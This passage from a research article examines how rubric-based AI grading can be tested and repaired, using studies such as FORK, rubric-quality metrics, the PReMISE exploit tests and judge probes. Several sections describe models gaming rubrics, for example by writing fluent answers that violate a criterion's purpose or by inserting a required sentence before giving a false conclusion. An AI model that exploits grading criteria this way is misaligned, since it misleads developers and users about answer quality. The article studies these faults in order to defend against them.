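| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
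| FORK ($\beta = 1$) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Neither change to the rubric's balance had much effect. On HealthBench, giving absence-based criteria more weight lowered the preference rate from 7.1% to 6.3%, while the two general criteria raised it to 18.5%. These results count against the simplest version of the presence explanation, in which the harm comes from the proportions of the two kinds of criteria. They don't rule out a broader version, in which the harm comes from errors and padding that no criterion covers. For example, giving more weight to a ban on inventing eligibility rules does not discourage false claims about doses.

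The two general criteria were supposed to cover everything, so their failure needs another explanation. A judge gives each of them a single verdict for the whole answer, so once a long answer fails because of one false sentence, a second doesn't lower its score. FORK deducts points for each bad sentence, so removing any of them raises the score. Weight may matter too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that one general criterion about staying in scope and suiting the user raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, but that criterion had as much weight as an average ProRubric group. It also required nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria that measured the improvement.

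The evidence for FORK's success has a similar weakness. Ryu and colleagues measured preference with the prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, which stresses accuracy and conciseness, and FORK rewards almost exactly those qualities. The model was also preferred 84.8% of the time under a second prompt, but GPT-5.4 was the evaluator and no people compared the answers. In GPT-5.4's detailed ratings, FORK's main gains over the base model were in completeness and safety. Its factual correctness score was 4.81 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the base model and 3.77 after ordinary rubric training, so FORK prevented most of the loss in accuracy but did not improve on the base model.

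The method slightly reduces coverage, with recall of 32.5% against 35.7%, though setting $\beta$ to 1.25 raises recall to 35.8%. Grading also takes more work, because the judge must match, weigh and fact-check sentences as well as apply the rubric. Asking the judge directly which sentences are necessary would take fewer steps, but the training judge's answers correlated at only 0.53 with those of stronger models, so Ryu and colleagues developed the credit system instead. The judge did better at setting the threshold (0.76) and checking facts (0.70).

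FORK addresses what the rubric leaves out, but it counts every sentence equally. Suppose Answer A has 20 sentences, all true and necessary except the conclusion that the drug works. With precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.7, it gets a reward of 0.81. Answer B, with perfect precision and the same recall, gets 0.82. Answer A's false conclusion could lead the doctor to prescribe a useless drug, but it lowers the reward by about as much as a harmless, irrelevant sentence would.

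## How to test a rubric for both faults and what repairs cost

A developer who discovers a rubric's faults only after training a model on it has already paid for the training. To find them earlier, the developer needs a claim about the rubric's validity that a test could show to be false. "Answers with unsafe conclusions score lower than answers with safe ones" is such a claim, because a single tie like the one between Answers A and B refutes it. "This rubric measures good medical advice" is so vague that almost no result could refute it.

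To test for construct underrepresentation, the developer compares answers that differ in something important and checks whether their scores differ too. The test for construct-irrelevant variance uses answers that differ only in something unimportant, so their scores should stay the same. Paired edits test a judge in the same way. A failed test shows that the rubric and judge together have a fault, but not how often it affects the scores of ordinary answers. Passing is evidence only about the differences the developer tried.

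### Measuring the faults from the rubric's text

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Ankit Aich and colleagues at the company Snorkel AI try to measure both faults without grading any answers. They start with the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each of $N$ experts says whether a criterion is essential to the task. If $n_i$ of them say yes to criterion $i$, then

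$$\text{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if every expert considers the criterion essential and −1 if none does. With five experts, three votes give 0.2 and two votes give −0.2.

For each task, GPT-5.5 invented five specialists and voted in each role, with no human experts voting. The specialists for a task about emergency heart patients included a paramedic and a cardiologist. Because one model cast all five votes, its blind spots probably affect them all.

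Aich and colleagues measure underrepresentation with a score they call representativeness. The simulated experts list the task's objectives, give each a weight $W_j$ for its importance, and rate how relevant every criterion is to every objective. From the ratings and the rubric's points, a program works out the share of the points that serves each objective, $A_j$. Then

$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \text{JSD}(W \,\|\, A)$$

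JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A rubric therefore gets a representativeness of 1 if it divides its points in proportion to the importance of the objectives.

Representativeness can reveal that a rubric neglects a topic, but not whether the rubric requires responses to be right about it. Suppose the panel finds two objectives in the doctor's question: working out what caused the fall in blood pressure (60% of the importance) and describing the fall properly (40%). Suppose also that the criteria about the control group and the conclusion serve only the first objective and are worth five of the ten points, while the other four criteria serve only the second and are worth the rest. Representativeness is then 0.99. If the developer deletes the criterion about the conclusion, representativeness falls only to 0.93.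 If the developer instead replaces that criterion with "discusses the limits of the study", also worth three points, representativeness stays at 0.99 because the new criterion serves the same objective.

To measure irrelevant variance, Aich and colleagues calculate contamination, the share of points on criteria that the model classifies as background or irrelevant. Contamination matches Messick's idea more loosely, because variance depends on the answers as well as the rubric. The blood pressure rubric would probably have no contamination, since all six criteria concern statistics, even though a model can earn points by listing limitations out of habit.

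### Planting defects in expert rubrics

Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged good rubrics to test whether these measures respond to real faults. They first drew up a list of nine defects from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics.

| Defect | What is wrong | Main effect on the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words like "clear" have no agreed standard | Relevance falls slightly |
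| Ungrounded verification | Graders must check facts without a reference or procedure | Relevance falls slightly |
| Non-atomic criteria | One verdict covers several requirements | Average relevance rises |
| Missing criteria | Nothing checks a requirement of the task | Fewer criteria, slightly lower representativeness |
| Rigid criteria | The rubric demands one form or method where others would do | Content validity ratio falls |
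| Redundant criteria | Two criteria score the same thing | Redundancy rises |
| Misaligned criteria | The rubric scores something the task didn't ask for | Content validity ratio falls |
| Hackable criteria | Surface features can earn full marks | Content validity ratio falls most |
| Miscalibrated weights | Minor points make up for failing at the main task | Weights stop matching importance |

The researchers took 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional documents such as reports and half for programming tasks. They planted each of the first eight defects in half of every rubric's criteria, which made 480 damaged rubrics. For 15 of the tasks, they also damaged a quarter or three quarters of the criteria, which added 240 rubrics and brought the total to 720. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the defects, and GPT-5.5 scored the results.

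The instructions for making a criterion hackable suggested, among other things, that it reward "mentioning a term rather than being correct about it". Hackability had the largest effect of any defect, lowering the average content validity ratio by about 0.7. The effect was nearly the same size with three models from other companies. A simulated panel can therefore recognise at least some criteria that reward mentions. But many of the planted criteria may have been easy to spot, because the instructions also suggested keywords, headings and word counts.

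The two measures named for Messick's faults did less well. Representativeness scores fell modestly when criteria were missing. Contamination scores did not change significantly with any of the eight defects, so a low contamination score is poor evidence that a rubric is free of irrelevant variance.

Average relevance rose when the researchers merged criteria, because a compound criterion relates to more of the task. A developer who selected rubrics by average relevance would therefore favor compound criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges gave undeserved partial credit on such criteria.

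Aich and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to name the planted defect from the changes in 17 measures. It was right for 75.0% of the 480 rubrics, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the task and the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time. But the classifier's task was easier because it compared each damaged rubric with its clean original. Claude had no original to compare with, and its set also included 60 undamaged rubrics, only 18% of which it recognised as sound. A developer with a new rubric has no clean original either, so the 75.0% is weak evidence of how well the method would diagnose it.

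### Weights that run against importance

Aich and colleagues also ranked the criteria in each undamaged rubric by weight and by content validity ratio, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They could do this for 48 of the 60 rubrics, since in the other 12 the ratio was the same for every criterion. In 10 of the 48 the correlation was negative, meaning that criteria the panel considered less essential tended to be worth more points.

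The average correlation was 0.195. If the weights had nothing to do with importance, about half the correlations would be negative, so the experts did only slightly better than chance. The result also depends on GPT-5.5's judgment of what is essential, and in some of the ten cases the professional who wrote the rubric may have been right and the simulated panel wrong. The checks with other models covered three of the planted defects, not these ten rubrics.

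Another measure is the share of the score that an answer keeps if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. When all weights are positive, this is

$$1 - \frac{w_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the failed criterion. For the blood pressure rubric, failing the criterion about the conclusion leaves 1 − 3/10, or 0.7, which is exactly Answer A's score. Aich and colleagues report the worst case for each rubric, which is the essential criterion with the lowest weight. If the panel also called the mention of the control group essential, the retained share would be 0.8.

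The average for the 60 rubrics was 0.950, so an answer could fail something essential and still score 95%. This average reflects the rubrics' length as well as their writers' judgement. If a rubric has twenty equally weighted criteria, failing one lowers the score by 5 percentage points. The only ways to lower the average are to give the essential criteria much more weight or to stop scoring by adding up points. Aich and colleagues did not study rubrics with minimum requirements or penalties.

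### Answers written to exploit a criterion

A more direct test is to try to cheat the rubric. *PReMISE*, by researchers at Amazon, does this for rubrics that apply to many different questions. One model writes 500 answers for each criterion, all meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. A second model grades them from 0 to 10, and a third checks whether those that score 7 or more really are exploits. An exploit might be a customer-service answer that is fluent and confident but promises 60 days to return a product when the shop allows 30.

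Between 30% and 52% of attempts to fool the rubrics succeeded, depending on how the researchers had produced them. Agreement between judges was a poor predictor of the success rate. Two methods produced rubrics with nearly the same agreement (0.58 and 0.56), yet 33% of attempts succeeded against one and 52% against the other. The rubrics with the lowest agreement, 0.32, were the hardest to fool.

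The researchers then had a model revise the rubrics their own method had produced. The model could add a cap on the score, a clause naming something not to reward, or a rule that strength in one area can't make up for failure in another.

| | Successful exploits | Agreement between judges | Match with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubrics | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Revised, keeping agreement steady | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
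| Revised without regard to agreement | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

The revisions that blocked exploits best also reduced agreement the most, so a developer who insists on high agreement would reject some of them. The revised rubrics were no better at predicting which of two ordinary answers people prefer, as we would expect if ordinary answers rarely exploit a rubric. The revisions therefore matter mainly when a model is rewarded for exploiting the rubric, as it is in training.

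Human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model flagged, so the true rates may be lower than those in the table. A cleverer attacker might raise them, though. The test can prove that a criterion has a loophole, but finding none is much weaker evidence that none exists.

### Predicting verdicts without reading the answer

If a grader's verdicts depend on the answers, nobody should be able to predict them perfectly from the criteria alone. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from only the text of each criterion. The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, had graded medical answers with HealthBench's rubrics. The classifiers' accuracy, averaged over met and unmet criteria, was 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

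This could happen even with a perfect judge. Nearly every medical answer recommends seeing a doctor, and few give the correct dose of a rare drug for a child, so a perfect judge's verdicts on those two criteria would also be easy to predict. Criteria containing words like "not" and "fails" tended to get a verdict of "not met", which would usually be correct where the criterion describes a mistake that most answers avoid. The probe can identify criteria that hardly distinguish between answers, but not criteria that the judge marks for the wrong reasons.

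Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In one, a model wrote two answers to the same question, one meeting a criterion and one violating it. The judge told them apart in only 37.7% of 493 pairs and reversed them in 17.8%. Both answers were judged on the same criterion, so its difficulty cannot explain this result. Some of these failures may be due to the small model that wrote the answers, although the researchers inspected the pairs.

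In the other test, they reversed the criterion without changing the answer. The judge reversed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for another. These figures are harder to interpret, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. An answer that never mentions aspirin meets neither "recommends aspirin" nor "advises against aspirin". Most of the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times.

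*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes a test for construct-irrelevant variance. The researchers altered 545 exam responses by appending meaningless text, such as a second copy of the response, or by changing the spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure. They also generated off-topic responses. If meaningless text raises a score, the score is contaminated in almost any exam. Poor spelling should not lower the score in a science exam but may rightly do so in a language exam, so the developer has to define the construct before running the test.

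### Criteria that rise and fall together

When a rubric is meant to measure several distinct qualities, the developer can check whether their scores vary separately. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former management consultants grade 210 reports by three AI systems. The consultants gave each report separate marks from 0 to 3 for data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format.

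An experienced consultant had revised the criteria to prevent overlap, but the correlations between them still averaged 0.60. The highest, 0.74, was between data integrity and execution. The lowest, 0.45, was between data integrity and format, presumably because a report full of invented figures can still look professional. Asthana and colleagues conclude that the five criteria probably measure two or three underlying qualities.

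The correlations may not indicate a problem, since a report built on invented data will usually contain wrong calculations too. They could also come from a halo effect, because one expert gave all five marks for each report. The developer could test for this by having different experts mark different criteria. If the correlations fell sharply, the halo effect would be the likely cause. Asthana and colleagues had a second expert check the marks but not grade the reports independently, so they can't estimate how much of the variation in the marks is error.

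### What the repairs do to the blood pressure example

The repairs correct different problems. Suppose a judge is 75% accurate on whether a conclusion is justified and makes no mistakes on the other criteria. The table shows the average scores of Answer A, which wrongly concludes that the drug works, and Answer B, which doesn't. It assumes that giving the judge an official answer would raise its accuracy on the conclusion to 95%.

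| Repair | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75 | 6.25 |
| Require the answer to state why the missing control group matters | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| Give the judge an official answer | 7.15 | 6.85 |
| Deduct 3 points for claiming that the drug works | 4.75 | 6.25 |
| Take the majority verdict of five independent graders | 7.31 | 6.69 |

The official answer and the extra graders make the verdicts more accurate, but at best this produces a tie, because the two answers earn equal scores under the rubric when it is applied correctly. Answer B comes out ahead only if the criteria change.

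### Rewriting mentions as assertions

The cheapest repair is to reword the criterion, for example by replacing "mentions the missing control group" with "states that, without a control group, the study cannot show that the drug caused the fall". The developer pays for an expert's time once, and the criterion stays easy to mark.

More specific wording can also greatly increase agreement between judges. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, graded AI models on emotional support. When they reworded criteria so that judges could count something, disagreement between strong judges fell by 85%, but it barely changed for a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Better wording therefore can't make up for a judge's inability to apply it. The fall in disagreement also doesn't show that the countable features were the ones that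 comfort people.

Irrelevant variance comes back when a model learns to include the required sentence. An answer could say that a study without a control group cannot prove what caused the fall, and then tell the doctor that the drug works. It would get the two points for the assertion, and its total would be the same as Answer A's under the old rubric. The new wording also penalises good answers that the rubric's author did not foresee, a defect that Aich and colleagues call rigidity.

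### Giving graders the official answer

The developer can show the judge a correct answer instead of rewriting each criterion. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six inexpensive judges, which were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 set to different amounts of reasoning, graded the same answers to twelve questions under three conditions. Reliability here is the share of score variation that comes from differences between answers.

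| What the judge saw | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less consistent and raised scores by an average of 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still tell good answers from bad ones on a maths question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of what it had been.

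This fits the evidence that judges do best when they have something to compare an answer with. It also suggests a developer can keep a criterion about soundness without paying for a better judge. In the main experiment, where judges had the full rubric, the most expensive models gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones. Whoever works out the official answer bears the expense instead, and a legal strategy or a difficult diagnosis may not have a single official answer.

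Three of the twelve questions were essays for which the exam board had published no answer, so the official answer couldn't help there. Even with detailed criteria, the judges gave all six models' essays nearly the same score. Lin had no human marks to compare with these scores, so we can't rule out that the essays were equally good.

Scores may also depend on how closely an answer resembles the official one, a source of irrelevant variance that the lack of human marks leaves untested. Lin checked that the official answers earned nearly full marks (99.0%) and that blank sheets earned nothing, but neither check includes a correct answer that looks different from the official one. If the official answer recommends a paired t-test, a judge may mark down the equivalent one-sample test on the differences. A developer could look for this by having an expert write several correct answers that use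 different methods.

Length did not seem to distort the scores, since Claude's answers were more than twice as long as GPT's and both averaged about 87%. However, a preference for length could still have raised Claude's scores if its answers were otherwise slightly worse.

### Adding absence-based criteria

Criteria about what an answer should avoid can expose faults that a list of desirable content misses. Huang and colleagues scored nine qualities, including restraint in giving advice, since people in distress often want someone to listen. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the restraint score fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the average of all nine fell by only 0.32, so the decline would have been easy to miss without a separate score. The scores come from AI judges whose agreement with people was weak. However, telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving problems raised its restraint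 score by 3.46 points, so the judges were at least responding to something in its behaviour.

A specific prohibition, such as the deduction for claiming that the drug works, is easy to grade but covers only one kind of mistake. General prohibitions cover more, but Ryu and colleagues found that adding two of them to every rubric did little to stop medical answers from getting worse during training.

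Absence-based criteria also reward answers for saying little. Suppose the blood pressure rubric gives three points for not claiming that the drug works, instead of deducting three for claiming it. A blank page then scores 3 out of 13. A vague answer that lists the standard topics but reaches no conclusion scores higher, though it doesn't help the doctor. Deducting points avoids rewarding the blank page, but a vague answer is still less likely to lose points than one that reaches a conclusion.

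### Keeping difficult criteria and paying for more graders

A developer can also keep a criterion on which graders disagree and have several experts mark it. If each expert is right about the conclusion 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 84% of the time and the majority of five 90%. This keeps the criterion that matters most to the doctor. But having five experts grade 400 answers takes 2,000 readings, and the developer has to pay for them again with every new model.

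Using the same AI judge repeatedly is cheaper but reduces error much less. Huang and colleagues found that differences between judge models were about 15 times as large as differences between repeated runs of one judge, so averaging repeated runs would remove only the smaller source of error.

Lin concludes that one judge with a full rubric is enough, because average reliability was 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six. But this statistic estimates the reliability of a single judge's score, so adding judges wouldn't raise it even if averaging their scores gave a more reliable result. The conclusion is still sensible for those exams, because a single judge's reliability of 0.92 can't be improved much. It doesn't carry over to criteria on which experts often disagree.

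Adding graders doesn't correct for mistakes or tastes they share. Huang and colleagues cite research in which agreement about the quality of conversations stays low even with 100 ratings per item, and depends on the raters' identity and culture. In such cases, more raters make the average more precise, but it still reflects the people the developer recruited. This is a bigger worry for emotional support than for the blood pressure study, where training in statistics is enough to settle most of the question.

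### Adding a holistic rating

An expert's overall rating can reflect a serious flaw that no criterion covers. Asthana and colleagues provide some evidence on how much broad expert ratings add to a checklist. Besides the five marks, each report was graded on an average of 15 yes-or-no checks, such as whether a particular figure was correct. The share of checks a report passed correlated at 0.80 with its average mark, so the two mostly agreed.

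The checks and the experts' marks differed more on which reports were good enough to use. Of the 59 reports that passed at least 80% of their checks, only 29 also averaged the required 2.5 out of 3 on the experts' marks. The experts evidently saw weaknesses that the checks missed, although the size of the gap depends on the two thresholds the researchers chose, and an average of five broad marks isn't quite a holistic rating.

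Asthana and colleagues also rejected any report with a zero on one of the five marks. They note that this rule never changed a decision, but they keep it as a safeguard. It can't change one, because a report with one zero and four perfect marks averages 2.4, which is already below the threshold. A minimum requirement has an effect only if an answer that fails it could pass the other rules.

A holistic rating brings back the influences that separate criteria were meant to exclude, such as length, fluency and a confident tone. It can also be unclear what the rating measures. Camuffo and colleagues asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed, which was the better idea, and which was better written. The results for success and for the better idea differed by only 0.3 points, while the results for writing differed from both by more than 12. The model evidently distinguished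 the question about writing from the other two. But a good idea can fail as a business, so the near-identical results for those two may mean that the model answered both from the same general impression.

The developer can have experts rate a sample of answers without seeing the rubric scores, and keep the ratings separate from the scores, because averaging them would carry these influences into the total. Answer A would then stand out because it scored 7 out of 10 but a statistician considers it unsafe to act on, and the developer would learn from the statistician's reason which criterion to change. The sample has to include answers with high scores, because a hospital would be most inclined to trust those.
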